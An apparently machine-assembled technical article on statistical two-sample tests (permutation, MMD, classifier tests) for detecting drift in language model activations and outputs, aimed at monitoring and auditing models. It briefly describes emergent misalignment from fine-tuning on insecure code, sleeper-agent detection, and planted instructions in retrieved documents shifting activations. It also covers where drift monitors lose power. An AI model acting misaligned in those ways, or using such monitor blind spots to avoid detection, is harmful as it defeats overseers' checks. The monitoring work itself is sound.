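# Two-sample tests on embeddings and activations for detecting representational drift

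## Representations, drift and what a two-sample test asks

A large language model turns text into vectors (long lists of numbers), transforms them layer by layer, and uses the result to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. Changing the model changes the vectors, possibly before anyone sees a difference in what it writes. Representational drift is a change over time in the vectors a model produces for comparable inputs. To look for it, researchers collect one sample of vectors before a possible change (the reference sample) and another afterwards (the new sample). They then apply a two-sample test, a procedure for deciding whether both samples could have come from the same distribution.

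A model that passed its safety tests at release may change afterward. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, lists three ordinary ways this happens: providers update models without changing their names, businesses fine-tune them for jobs such as medical triage, and training pipelines train a model on its own filtered outputs.

### Activations, the residual stream and embeddings

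Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer maps each token to a vector, then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the vectors, computes an update and adds it back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The vector at layer $\ell$ and token position $j$ is therefore the token's starting vector plus whatever the layers so far have added. An activation, written $h_{\ell,j}$, is the vector at one layer and position for one input. In the residual stream, it has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

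A prompt of 100 tokens in a 32-layer model yields 3,200 of these vectors, so anyone collecting a sample has to choose which to keep. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, keeps the vectors for the prompt's final token at six depths between layer 4 and layer 24. The final token is a popular choice because its vectors are the only ones that can depend on the whole prompt.

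People often use "embedding" for residual stream vectors too, which causes some confusion. The word is more useful for a vector that represents a whole text. Such a vector can come from the model under study or from a separate encoder, and the difference matters a lot for drift.

Reading a model's own activations requires access to its internals, and the coordinates are specific to that model. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that touches it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. The alternative is to pass the model's written answers through a fixed external encoder. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) does this with a small public encoder that turns each answer into 384 numbers, and measures how far an answer lies from the average of known safe ones. Nobody retrains the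 encoder between measurements, so each coordinate keeps the same meaning over time. However, this method can't detect changes in the model that don't affect its text.

*Data Kernel Perspective Space Performance Guarantees for Synthetic Data from Transformer Models* (2026) states the external approach compactly. A model $f$ answers queries $q_1,\dots,q_m$ with some randomness, and an encoder $g$ turns each answer into a vector. The model's profile is the list of average vectors $\mu_j = \mathbb{E}[g(f(q_j))]$, and the distance between two models is the distance between their lists. Comparing averages misses a change that only widens or narrows the range of answers. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, avoid this by comparing the full sets of response vectors for each prompt.

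### What happens to a model after training

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, more specific dataset. Developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during this training. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains fewer parameters. It freezes an original weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product is added to it, giving $W + BA$. For a square matrix of width 4,096 and thin matrices of width 16, that is about 131,000 trainable parameters instead of 16.8 million. Even with so few trained parameters, LoRA changes the input to every later layer.

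Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour on topics unrelated to the training data. The best-known case is emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful data leads to broad harmful behaviour. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises the original experiment by Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned models on answers containing insecure code. The models then behaved in toxic ways on general prompts. Fine-tuning on secure code, or on insecure code with an educational framing, did not have this effect.

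The resulting behaviour can be rare. Kaplan cites a replication on nine open models with a misalignment rate of 0.68%, compared with 0.07% without the fine-tuning. At that rate, an evaluator who reads 200 answers has about a one in four chance of seeing no misaligned answers. This is a large part of the appeal of examining a model's internal representations.

### A two-sample test on eight numbers

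The null hypothesis of a two-sample test is that both samples come from the same distribution, $P = Q$. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) describes a procedure in which the tester chooses a significance level, computes a statistic that summarises the difference between the samples, computes its p-value, and rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value is below that level. The p-value is the probability of a statistic at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true.

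Suppose, for simplicity, that each activation is a single number. Running four prompts through the old model gives 2, 3, 4 and 6. Running four other prompts of the same kind through the new model gives 5, 7, 8 and 9. The means are 3.75 and 7.25, a difference of 3.5. Is that more than we would expect from chance alone?

A permutation test works by reshuffling the labels. If the null hypothesis is true, the labels "reference" and "new" are arbitrary, and every split of the eight numbers into two groups of four was equally likely. Of the 70 possible splits, four give a difference of at least 3.5 in either direction, so the p-value is 4/70, or 0.057. The test therefore does not reject the null hypothesis at the conventional 5% level. If the 5 and the 6 had been swapped, only two splits would have been as extreme, the p-value would have been 0.029, and the test would have rejected the null hypothesis.

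The significance level caps the false positive rate, which is how often the test reports a change when there is none. Power is the probability that the test detects a change of a given size, and it can be zero when samples are small. With three numbers on each side, a permutation test has only 20 possible splits, so its smallest two-sided p-value is 0.10 and it can never reject at the 5% level, however large the change. Failing to reject with a low-power test is therefore very poor evidence of stability.

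The reshuffling works with any statistic, and on vectors as well as single numbers. With larger samples, a computer draws some thousands of random splits instead of listing them all. Leshin and colleagues apply the method to response vectors, shuffling only within each prompt so that differences between prompts are not mistaken for differences between models. The test's power, however, does depend on dimension. Lopez-Paz and Oquab note that classical tests, such as the t-test and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, are efficient only on one-dimensional data, so choosing a statistic for vectors with thousands of entries takes real work.

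### Three reasons why the vectors might differ

A rejection means the two samples probably came from different distributions, but it does not show why. The inputs, the model or the measurement may have changed.

Inputs change when users ask about new topics. They also change within a single conversation, because everything said so far is part of the input, and this can cause large shifts in the model's representations. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found a direction in a model's activations that separated factual from non-factual answers, then replayed a scripted conversation about machine consciousness. For questions on that topic, the separation reversed, with factual answers falling on the non-factual side. Generic science questions stayed roughly where they were. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu,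 Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured a similar shift away from a model's default persona when a simulated user was in emotional distress.

A single injected instruction is enough to shift a model's activations, even though its weights stay the same. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, compared activations before and after a model processed a retrieved document, and a simple linear classifier detected almost perfectly whether the document contained planted instructions. They call this "task drift", and the earlier activations return in a new conversation. Model drift is a change in the weights, so it is present in every conversation.

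Measurement is probably the easiest of the three sources to overlook. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran the same models on the same prompts in BF16 and FP16, two 16-bit number formats that round differently. Between 49% and 100% of prompts produced different outputs, even though the models always picked their most probable token. Rounding error also built up in the internal states on every prompt, including those where the outputs agreed. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the type and number of graphics processors and the batch size (the number of requests processed together) can also change outputs.

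In December 2025, the monitor built by Leshin and colleagues flagged a change at the provider Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. The detection was statistically correct because the output distribution had changed, but it was a false positive for anyone monitoring for altered weights.

The prompt template and the token position are also part of the measurement. *Represented but misread* (2026) describes a model, Apertus, that lost its ability to tell human from AI-written text after supervised fine-tuning. Swapping mid-network internal states between the versions before and after fine-tuning had no effect on the answers when done at the text's own tokens, but transferred the whole difference when done at the question and answer cue after the text. A drift test that sampled only the text tokens would have left out the states that accounted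 for the change in answers.

### What a fixed prompt set does

Running the same prompts through both versions, instead of sampling live traffic where the inputs also shift, fixes most of this. If the template, layer, token position, number format and hardware are also held constant, only the weights can differ. Each prompt then gives a pair of vectors, whose difference is $\delta_{\ell,j} = h^{\text{new}}_{\ell,j} - h^{\text{old}}_{\ell,j}$.

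If the vectors come from the model's answers, fixing the prompts is not enough, because two versions may write different answers and the difference in text alone changes the activations. Feeding both versions the same text avoids this problem. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) runs the original and the fine-tuned model on 10,000 samples of ordinary pretraining text and averages $\delta$ over the first five tokens.

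Hardware is harder to keep constant, particularly over months. A sensible control is to rerun the saved old checkpoint on the new set-up, since any difference from its earlier readings must come from the measurement. Kaplan applies the same idea to behavioural testing with a "null test", which compares two independent samples from one unchanged model and should find zero difference.

The choice of prompts affects what the comparison can detect. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), fine-tuning shifted activations roughly three to five times as far on prompts aimed at the behaviour it instilled as on neutral prompts. Someone who does not know what the fine-tuning was about will often be using neutral prompts.

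### Why "something changed" is nearly always true

When the prompts are fixed, the null hypothesis that nothing changed is almost always false after a model update, because an activation depends on all the weights that feed into it and nearly any update will change it at least slightly. The main exception is an update confined to layers above the one being read. If the computation is also deterministic, a difference between the two versions' activations on a single prompt is enough to disprove the null hypothesis without a statistical test.

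If the prompts are treated as a random sample from a larger population, a test will still detect even a tiny shift once the sample is large enough. For example, if an update shifts one coordinate by a hundredth of its standard deviation across prompts, a test with 100 prompts per side will almost certainly miss it, but one with about 157,000 per side has 80% power. Pairing the vectors by prompt sharply reduces the number needed, because most of the variation between prompts then cancels.

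A model's outputs can reveal changes nearly as well as its internal representations. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent models the letter "x" and recorded the log-probabilities of the first token of the reply. These log-probabilities vary between requests even when the model is unchanged, so the researchers used a permutation test on the averages. The test could detect as little as one step of ordinary fine-tuning, although LoRA updates were harder to detect.

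Statisticians have complained about this for decades. *REACT to NHST* (2023) quotes the psychologist Jacob Cohen's remark that the null hypothesis, taken literally, is "always false in the real world". *When Is a Relevance Threshold Statistically Resolvable?* (2026) states the problem formally. Let $\theta$ be the true effect and $\Delta$ the smallest effect that matters, with $0 < |\theta| < \Delta$. As the sample grows, the probability of rejecting "no difference" tends to one, and so does the probability of establishing that the difference is negligible. The two conclusions are compatible because the effect is nonzero but smaller than $\Delta$. A stricter significance level does not help, because "no difference" is the wrong hypothesis to test.

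It is better to keep four questions apart:

- Has anything changed?
- By how much?
- In a direction that matters?
- Will behaviour follow?

A plain two-sample test only tests whether anything has changed, so it adds little after a known update, when a change is already expected. It is more useful when nobody has announced an update, or for checking that a supposedly identical copy is identical.

The size of a change needs a separate estimate, because a p-value does not measure the size of an effect, as the Association for Psychological Science's *Statistics organization speaks out on p values* states. One option is to build a tolerance into the null hypothesis. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) does this for behaviour scores, testing whether the distance between two versions of a model exceeds a chosen $\epsilon$ rather than zero. Choosing $\epsilon$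 is harder for activations because they have no natural unit. It is reasonable to use the change caused by a harmless update as a reference. Kaplan, for example, compares fine-tuning on subtly harmful medical advice with fine-tuning on correct advice.

The size of a shift is also a poor guide to how dangerous it is. *Narrow Finetuning* found clear traces in models trained on false facts about baking cakes as well as in models trained on risky financial advice, and mixing ordinary pretraining text into the training data removed most of the effect. How far the activations move seems to depend heavily on how uniform the training data is. Judging whether a shift matters requires some prior idea of which directions correspond to harmfulness, deception or another property of concern.

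Even a shift along such a direction may not change what the model writes. When Kaplan fine-tuned a small reasoning model on data with growing shares of harmful advice, the model's internal readings moved steadily, but its answers hardly changed until the share reached 90%.

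## Maximum mean discrepancy and kernel tests

A test that measures only the distance between the average reference vector and the average new vector misses any change that leaves the average the same. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can detect such changes because it compares every vector with every other. If both samples come from the same distribution, two vectors from one sample should be no more alike, on average, than two vectors from different samples. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012) gives the standard account of MMD and the tests that use it.

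### From similarity to distance

A kernel is a function $k(x,y)$ that scores how similar two points are. The usual choice for vectors is the Gaussian kernel,

$$k(x,y) = \exp\left(-\frac{\|x-y\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

which equals 1 when the points coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth $\sigma$ sets how quickly it falls.

A similarity score is a kernel only if it is an inner product of features, $k(x,y) = \langle \phi(x), \phi(y) \rangle$, where $\phi$ turns a point into a list of numbers. For the linear kernel, $k(x,y) = x^\top y$, the features are the vector's entries. For the Gaussian kernel, the list is infinitely long, but we don't need to compute it because $k$ gives the inner product directly.

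Let $\mu_P = \mathbb{E}[\phi(X)]$ be the average features of a distribution $P$. The MMD between $P$ and $Q$ is the distance between their average features, $\|\mu_P - \mu_Q\|$. Squaring it and multiplying out gives

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(X,X')] + \mathbb{E}[k(Y,Y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(X,Y)],$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from $P$, and $Y$ and $Y'$ are independent draws from $Q$. The distance between average features is therefore also the similarity within the two samples minus the similarity between them.

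MMD is called "maximum" because it equals the largest difference between a function's averages under $P$ and $Q$, among all functions with norm at most 1 in the space that the kernel defines. Gretton and colleagues call the function that reaches this maximum the witness function. At a point $t$ it is proportional to $\mathbb{E}[k(X,t)] - \mathbb{E}[k(Y,t)]$, so it is positive where reference points are more common and negative where new points are. After a rejection, the vectors with the most extreme witness values show which prompts to read first.

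With $n$ reference vectors $x_i$ and $m$ new vectors $y_j$, the usual estimate replaces each expectation with an average over pairs:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}{}^2_u = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} k(x_i,x_j) + \frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} k(y_i,y_j) - \frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i,y_j).$$

The first two sums leave out each point's similarity to itself, which is always 1 for a Gaussian kernel and would push the estimate up. Without those terms the estimate is unbiased. It can be negative even though it estimates a squared distance, but this doesn't make the test invalid.

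### Four numbers by hand

For example, suppose the reference sample is {0, 1} and the new sample is {2, 3}. With a Gaussian kernel with $\sigma = 1$, two numbers that are 1 apart have similarity 0.607, two that are 2 apart have 0.135, and two that are 3 apart have 0.011.

Each sample contains one pair, with similarity 0.607. The four cross-sample pairs have similarities 0.135, 0.011, 0.607 and 0.135, which average 0.222. The squared MMD is therefore 0.607 + 0.607 − 2 × 0.222, or about 0.77.

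To find out whether 0.77 is large, a permutation test recomputes it for every way of splitting the four numbers into two pairs.

| Split | Similarity within the pairs | Average similarity between them | Squared MMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| {0, 1} and {2, 3} | 0.607 and 0.607 | 0.222 | 0.77 |
| {0, 3} and {1, 2} | 0.011 and 0.607 | 0.371 | −0.12 |
| {0, 2} and {1, 3} | 0.135 and 0.135 | 0.458 | −0.64 |

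Each row stands for two labelled splits, since either pair could be the reference. Two of the six splits reach 0.77, the largest value, so the p-value is 1/3. The samples don't overlap, but with only four points the test can never reject at the 5% level, however far apart the samples are.

### Why the p-value comes from reshuffling

A t-test needs no reshuffling because its statistic has a known distribution when nothing has changed. For MMD, Gretton and colleagues show that when $P = Q$, the estimate multiplied by the sample size approaches an infinite weighted sum of squared normal variables, each shifted to have mean zero. The weights depend on the kernel and on $P$, which is unknown. Kraevskiy and Prokhorov (2026), in *Change Detection in Probability Flow ODE*, use a known $P$, the standard normal, but still have to simulate the null distribution because its probabilities have no closed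 formula.

When $P \neq Q$, the estimate is roughly normal around the true squared MMD, with an error that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$. The estimate multiplied by $n$ grows in proportion to $n$, while the rejection threshold for this scaled estimate approaches a constant, so the test's power tends to one.

Gretton and colleagues also derive thresholds that hold for every distribution, but these are very conservative. With a Gaussian kernel, a 5% level, and $n$ points per side, the threshold for the estimate that includes each point's similarity to itself is $\sqrt{2/n}\,(1+\sqrt{2\ln 20})$. At this threshold, the test needs at least 12 points per side to reject even when the samples form two tight, completely separate clusters.

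A permutation test avoids both problems. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, prefer it to estimating the null distribution directly because it is simpler and, with a careful implementation, faster. The test computes all pairwise similarities once, and each reshuffle only changes which ones count as within-sample or between-sample. For 1,000 vectors per side, the table holds four million similarities, which is easily manageable. For much larger samples, Gretton and colleagues give a version whose computation time grows linearly with sample size, though its estimates are noisier.

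These formulas require the two samples to be independent. Using the same prompts for both samples violates this requirement, so the tester should swap labels only within each prompt's pair of vectors.

### Equal means, different spread or shape

With a linear kernel, the squared MMD is the squared distance between the two averages. Comparing average activations, as *Narrow Finetuning* does, is therefore in effect using MMD with a linear kernel.

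Suppose one coordinate of an activation is −1 or 1 with equal probability before an update, and −3 or 3 with equal probability afterwards. Both means are zero, so the MMD with a linear kernel is zero, and running more prompts won't help the test detect the change. A Gaussian kernel with $\sigma = 1$ gives an average similarity of 0.568 within the old distribution, 0.500 within the new one and 0.068 between them, so the squared MMD is 0.93. Fine-tuning could cause a similar change in a real model if it pushed the activations for half the prompts one way along a direction and the other half the opposite way.

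A quadratic kernel, such as $(1 + xy)^2$, would also detect this change, because it responds to variances as well as means. As Kraevskiy and Prokhorov note, a polynomial kernel of degree $p$ responds to differences in moments up to order $p$. (The first moment is the mean, and the second determines the variance.) Every polynomial kernel therefore misses some changes. For example, Gretton and colleagues compare a normal distribution with a Laplace distribution of the same mean and variance. The Laplace distribution has a sharper peak and heavier tails, but a quadratic kernel cannot distinguish them. With a Gaussian kernel, the witness function dips at the centre and in the tails, where the Laplace distribution has more mass, and rises in between.

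Kraevskiy and Prokhorov tested a similar case in two dimensions, where a round cloud of points turned into a thin ring with almost the same mean. A generative model mapped the points to a standard normal distribution, and their monitor then computed MMD on sliding windows of 25 points. In a single run, the monitor raised an alarm within 20 time steps of the change.

A kernel is characteristic if the MMD is zero only when $P = Q$. Gaussian and Laplace kernels are characteristic, so an MMD test with either one will detect any fixed difference between $P$ and $Q$ given enough samples.

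The sample size needed to detect a difference can be very large, however. Gretton and colleagues illustrate this by drawing $m^2$ points from $P$ and defining $Q$ as the uniform distribution over those points. A sample of $m$ points from $Q$ contains no repeats about 60% of the time, and it is then indistinguishable from a sample from $P$. With samples of 250, no test could reliably distinguish a continuous $P$ from a $Q$ that consists of only 62,500 points. No test has good power against every possible change at a fixed sample size, so choosing a kernel means guessing which changes are likely.

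### Choosing the bandwidth

For a Gaussian kernel, the bandwidth $\sigma$ largely determines which differences the test can detect. If $\sigma$ is very small, every point is similar only to itself, and the test can respond only to exact or near-exact repeats. If $\sigma$ is very large, the squared MMD is approximately $\|\mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[Y]\|^2/\sigma^2$, so in practice the test only compares means.

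The most common compromise is the median heuristic, which sets $\sigma$ to the median distance between points in the pooled sample. For the pooled numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3, the six distances are 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3, so the median is 1.5. This bandwidth would have given a squared MMD of 0.72 instead of 0.77. The pooled sample ignores the labels, so every reshuffle has the same bandwidth and the permutation p-value remains valid. *Large sample analysis of the median heuristic* (2017) lists many papers that rely on this rule, although Gretton and colleagues offered it only as a heuristic.

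The rule works badly when the change is much smaller than the typical distance between points. To show this, Liu and colleagues built a dataset of nine clusters whose centres are the same in both distributions. The clusters are all round in $P$, but each has a different shape in $Q$. Most distances in the pooled sample are between points in different clusters, so a kernel with the median bandwidth is barely sensitive to the shape of any single cluster. Even the best single bandwidth did worse than a kernel that could vary from place to place.

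Activations from a mixed set of prompts plausibly show large gaps between languages or topics and a small effect of light fine-tuning within each group. To keep these gaps from affecting the test, one can set the similarity between two vectors to zero unless they come from the same prompt or topic.

Another option is to try several bandwidths. Picking the one with the smallest p-value would inflate the false positive rate, so the threshold has to allow for the number of attempts. MMDAgg, as described in *Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2023), does this by rejecting if any of its single-kernel tests rejects at a specially chosen cut-off, and it doesn't need to set any data aside. It is still a standard baseline. *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes* (2026) compares a new test with MMDAgg, the related MMD-FUSE, and plain MMD with the median bandwidth.

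### Learning a kernel from the data

Liu and colleagues go further and train a neural network to supply the kernel. Their deep kernel is

$$k_\omega(x,y) = \big[(1-\epsilon)\,\kappa(\psi_\omega(x), \psi_\omega(y)) + \epsilon\big]\, q(x,y),$$

where $\psi_\omega$ is the network, and $\kappa$ and $q$ are Gaussian kernels on its outputs and on the raw inputs. The small constant $\epsilon$ keeps the kernel characteristic even if the training goes wrong.

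Maximising the MMD alone would be a poor training goal, because multiplying a kernel by a constant greater than 1 raises the MMD without improving the test. Training instead maximises $J = \mathrm{MMD}^2/\sigma_{H_1}$, where $\sigma_{H_1}$ measures how much the estimate varies between samples when the distributions differ. For large samples, the kernel with the highest $J$ has close to the highest power.

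A kernel fitted to the difference between two samples will find a difference between them even if it is only noise. *Meta Two-Sample Testing* (2021) warns that choosing and testing a kernel on the same data leads to far too many rejections. The standard solution is to split the data, training the kernel on one part of each sample and running the permutation test on the rest. This leaves fewer points for the test, and a training part that is too small gives a kernel fitted to noise. According to the theory in Liu and colleagues, the share of data used for training should shrink as the total grows.

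The gain from learning a kernel depends heavily on the data. The table compares a deep kernel with a Gaussian kernel whose bandwidth was also tuned for power.

| Comparison | Samples per side | Power, Gaussian kernel | Power, deep kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle collisions with and without Higgs bosons (4 numbers each) | 3,000 | 38% | 40% |
| Real and computer-generated images of handwritten digits | 400 | 36% | 99.6% |
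| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1, two test sets of small photographs | 1,031 | 32% | 74% |

The deep kernel helps a great deal with images and very little with the physics data. It is hard to say whether activations are more like the images or the physics data. A Gaussian kernel on text embeddings is already a kind of deep kernel on text, with an encoder trained for a different purpose. Liu and colleagues comment that such kernels can work quite well, but only if the features happen to suit the difference between $P$ and $Q$.

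### Model Equality Testing

The most thorough application of MMD to language models compares the text they write. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) addresses a problem for customers of the many companies that charge for access to Llama, a family of models whose weights Meta publishes. The customer can't see what the company is really running. The company may have quantized the weights (stored them with fewer bits) to save money, fine-tuned the model, or added a watermark, a slight bias in word choice that later identifies the text as machine-written. The customer can check by sampling answers from both Meta's published weights and the company, then testing whether the two samples come from the same distribution.

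In the main experiments, 25 prompts asked a model to continue a 100-character snippet from Wikipedia in English, German, Spanish, French or Russian. Each completion was at most 50 tokens long. The researchers drew 250 completions per side, an average of ten per prompt, at temperature 1, which means sampling from the model's own probabilities without sharpening or flattening them. For prompts $x, x'$ and completions $y, y'$, their kernel is

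$$k\big((x,y),(x',y')\big) = \mathbf{1}\{x=x'\}\sum_{i=1}^{50}\mathbf{1}\{y_i = y'_i\}.$$

The Hamming kernel assigns a similarity of zero to completions of different prompts. For completions of the same prompt, it counts the positions where both have the same token. It is named after the Hamming distance, which counts the positions that differ.

The researchers had the reference weights, so they could simulate the null distribution by repeatedly drawing pairs of samples from the reference model. Estimating the null distribution by permutation instead gave similar power in a smaller check on two models.

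The test had a median power of 77.4% at the 5% level across the kinds of modification tested, but its power varied a lot between models.

| Model | Watermark | 4-bit weights | 8-bit weights | No change (false positives) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 100% | 93% | 79% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 62% | 100% | 8% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 54% | 100% | 100% | 6% |
| Mistral 7B | 72% | 89% | 30% | 4% |
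| Gemma-2 9B | 43% | 12% | 6% | 6% |

For Gemma-2 with 8-bit weights, the test rejected no more often than it did for the unchanged model. A pass is therefore much weaker evidence that nothing has changed for some models than for others, and an auditor would need to measure the test's power on the model in question before relying on a pass.

The fine-tuning experiment is the most relevant to drift. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3 8B with a low learning rate on 1,000 examples of either additional Wikipedia text or computer code. After one pass through the data (42 training steps), the test had more than 50% power on the Wikipedia prompts, even for the model trained on code, although power rose sooner for the one trained on Wikipedia. Small updates evidently affect the model's behavior on unrelated text, at least when training changes all the weights, as it did here. Still, a test with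 power just above 50% misses nearly half of such changes, and tests on log probabilities can detect smaller updates at lower cost.

### Why a kernel with a blind spot won

Gao and colleagues also tried two universal kernels. Universality is closely related to being characteristic, and it also guarantees that the MMD is zero only when the distributions are equal. The one-hot kernel is 1 if two completions are identical and 0 otherwise. The all-substrings kernel compares every substring of one completion with every substring of the other and counts the matches.

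With the Hamming kernel, the MMD can be zero even when two distributions differ. The kernel's average features are the frequencies of each token at each position, so it ignores how tokens combine. For example, a model might answer "yes sir" half the time and "no madam" half the time, then switch after an update to "yes madam" half the time and "no sir" half the time. Each word is as common at each position as before, so the Hamming MMD is zero, even though the model never gives either of its old answers.

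The Hamming test had the highest power at small sample sizes for every modification except 16-bit weights. On the Wikipedia prompts, it detected watermarks and quantization 79% to 100% of the time, while the one-hot test detected them only 4% or 5% of the time.

With Llama-3's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, there are around $5 \times 10^{256}$ combinations of a prompt and a 50-token completion, so two long completions sampled at temperature 1 are hardly ever identical. Nearly all the one-hot similarities are therefore zero, both within and between samples, and provide almost no information for the test. A Gaussian kernel with far too small a bandwidth has the same problem. Two completions of the same prompt often share a token at some position, so the Hamming kernel provides some information from almost every pair.

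Other results fit this explanation. On programming problems, where answers are more constrained and repeats presumably more common, the one-hot test's power against 4-bit weights rose to 77%. *AgentProv* (2026) uses essentially the same exact-match kernel to check which tools an AI agent chooses from a short list. With only a few options per question, identical choices are frequent, so the test loses little power by using a universal kernel.

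In practice, the Hamming kernel's power to tell 16-bit from 32-bit weights grew slowly with sample size, while other tests reached full power when they had enough completions. Gao and colleagues infer that the two precisions differ in ways the kernel doesn't capture well. A universal kernel is probably better when samples are plentiful and the kind of change is unknown, but with ten answers per prompt, it is better to use a kernel suited to the expected changes.

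### Commercial endpoints in summer 2024

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints, each one of four Llama models offered by one of nine companies. They lowered the significance level to 1% and flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions of Meta's weights. This lenient standard reduced the test's power, but the test still flagged 11 endpoints: all four at Amazon Bedrock, all four at Perplexity, two at Groq and one at Fireworks. Auditing an endpoint cost less than a dollar per set of prompts.

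The researchers collected the answers in July and August 2024, and one of the nine companies withdrew its endpoints during that time. Newer models have long since replaced the ones tested, so the figures can't be used to judge what any of these companies serves today.

When a test rejects, MMD also gives an idea of how large the change is, because it is a distance. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, a different model made by OpenAI. On a set of programming problems, the MMD between two versions correlated only moderately with the size of their accuracy difference ($R^2 = 0.39$), and the direction of that difference was inconsistent. Meta's 32-bit weights solved 67% of the problems, while the flagged versions of the same model from Fireworks and Amazon solved 68% and 52%, respectively.

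Later methods need less text when the auditor knows more about how the model produced it. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) has the provider and the auditor use the same random seed, which almost completely determines what the model should write. The auditor then checks the text token by token. This distinguished 4-bit weights from the original weights nearly perfectly within 300 tokens, whereas the Hamming test uses up to 12,500 tokens from the provider. MMD, however, needs only samples of text, so it also works when the provider does not cooperate.

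### MMD on a model's own activations

Published examples of using MMD directly to compare a language model's activations before and after an update seem to be very rare. *MMD-Flagger* (2025) computes MMD between feature vectors of a language model's generations, but it does so to detect hallucinations in a single fixed model.

Another near relative is a study by Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad (2026), in *Do Knowledge- and Reasoning-Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?* They ran permutation tests on the activations of five models with 7 to 31 billion parameters, comparing types of question within each model. At each layer they computed

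$$R = \frac{\|\mu_1 - \mu_0\|^2}{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_1) + \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_0)},$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the average activations for knowledge and reasoning questions, after a projection that keeps at least 95% of the variance, and the denominator is the total variance within the two groups. The numerator is the squared MMD with a linear kernel, so $R$ has the same limitation and only responds to differences in means.

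Their design is worth copying for drift tests. They used 100 questions on each of 16 subjects, eight of each type. Because questions on the same subject resemble each other, they reshuffled the labels of whole subjects instead of single questions. There are 12,870 ways to assign the labels, and the smallest possible p-value is 2/12,870. In a check that divided the subjects arbitrarily, a probe trained and tested on the same subjects gave a significant result, while a probe tested only on unseen subjects did not. In a drift test, prompts that share a template or come from the same conversation should likewise have their labels reshuffled as a group.

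Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad also found an alternative to data splitting. They used all the data to pick the layer with the largest $R$, but repeated that choice for every reshuffle so that the null distribution included the effect of searching. This saves data but takes a lot of computation.

Probes on the activations distinguished knowledge subjects from reasoning subjects in all five models, but a classifier given only the prompt text did nearly as well, and the difference was not significant. A drift test on live traffic could likewise detect a change in the prompts rather than in the model's representations.

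MMD tests on activations are probably scarce because anyone who can read a model's activations can usually run the same input through both versions, and comparing the two resulting vectors directly is far more sensitive than comparing two unpaired sets of vectors. Karvonen and colleagues use this direct comparison in a second method, which compresses activations with random projections and compares them with the auditor's own for the same tokens. It distinguished 4-bit weights from the original nearly perfectly with only two output tokens. MMD is more useful when such pairs are unavailable, for example when a company has kept activations from last month's traffic but not the prompts.

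## Tests that train a classifier to tell old from new

An MMD test needs a kernel, and it can lose most of its power if the kernel is poorly chosen. A classifier two-sample test instead trains a classifier to tell reference vectors from new ones, then checks whether the classifier beats chance on held-out vectors. If both samples come from the same distribution, no classifier can do better than guessing.

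### From labels to a p-value

Lopez-Paz and Oquab describe the procedure in five steps:

1. Label every reference vector 0 and every new vector 1.
2. Shuffle the labelled vectors and split them into a training set and a test set.
3. Train a classifier on the training set.
4. Compute its accuracy on the test set.
5. Compare that accuracy with what chance alone would produce.

The test can use any classifier. The classifiers tested included a neural network with a single hidden layer of 20 units, and more flexible versions did not improve the results significantly.

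With equally large samples and no change, the classifier labels each test vector correctly with probability 1/2. The number of correct labels among $n$ test vectors then follows a binomial distribution, so for large $n$ the accuracy is roughly normal with mean 1/2 and variance $1/(4n)$.

For example, suppose a classifier labels 116 of 200 test vectors correctly, an accuracy of 58%. The standard deviation under the null hypothesis is $\sqrt{1/800}$, or 0.035, so the result is 2.26 standard deviations above chance. The one-sided p-value is about 0.012 (0.014 from the exact binomial distribution), and the test rejects at the 5% level. The test is one-sided because only accuracy above chance counts as evidence of a change. The calculation assumes a single planned test, so repeated checks need a sequential version.

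Lopez-Paz and Oquab also give a formula for power. If the classifier's true accuracy is 58%, 200 test vectors give about 73% power at the 5% level. If it is 52%, the test needs about 3,900 vectors for 80% power. A larger training set can raise the true accuracy but leaves fewer vectors for the test.

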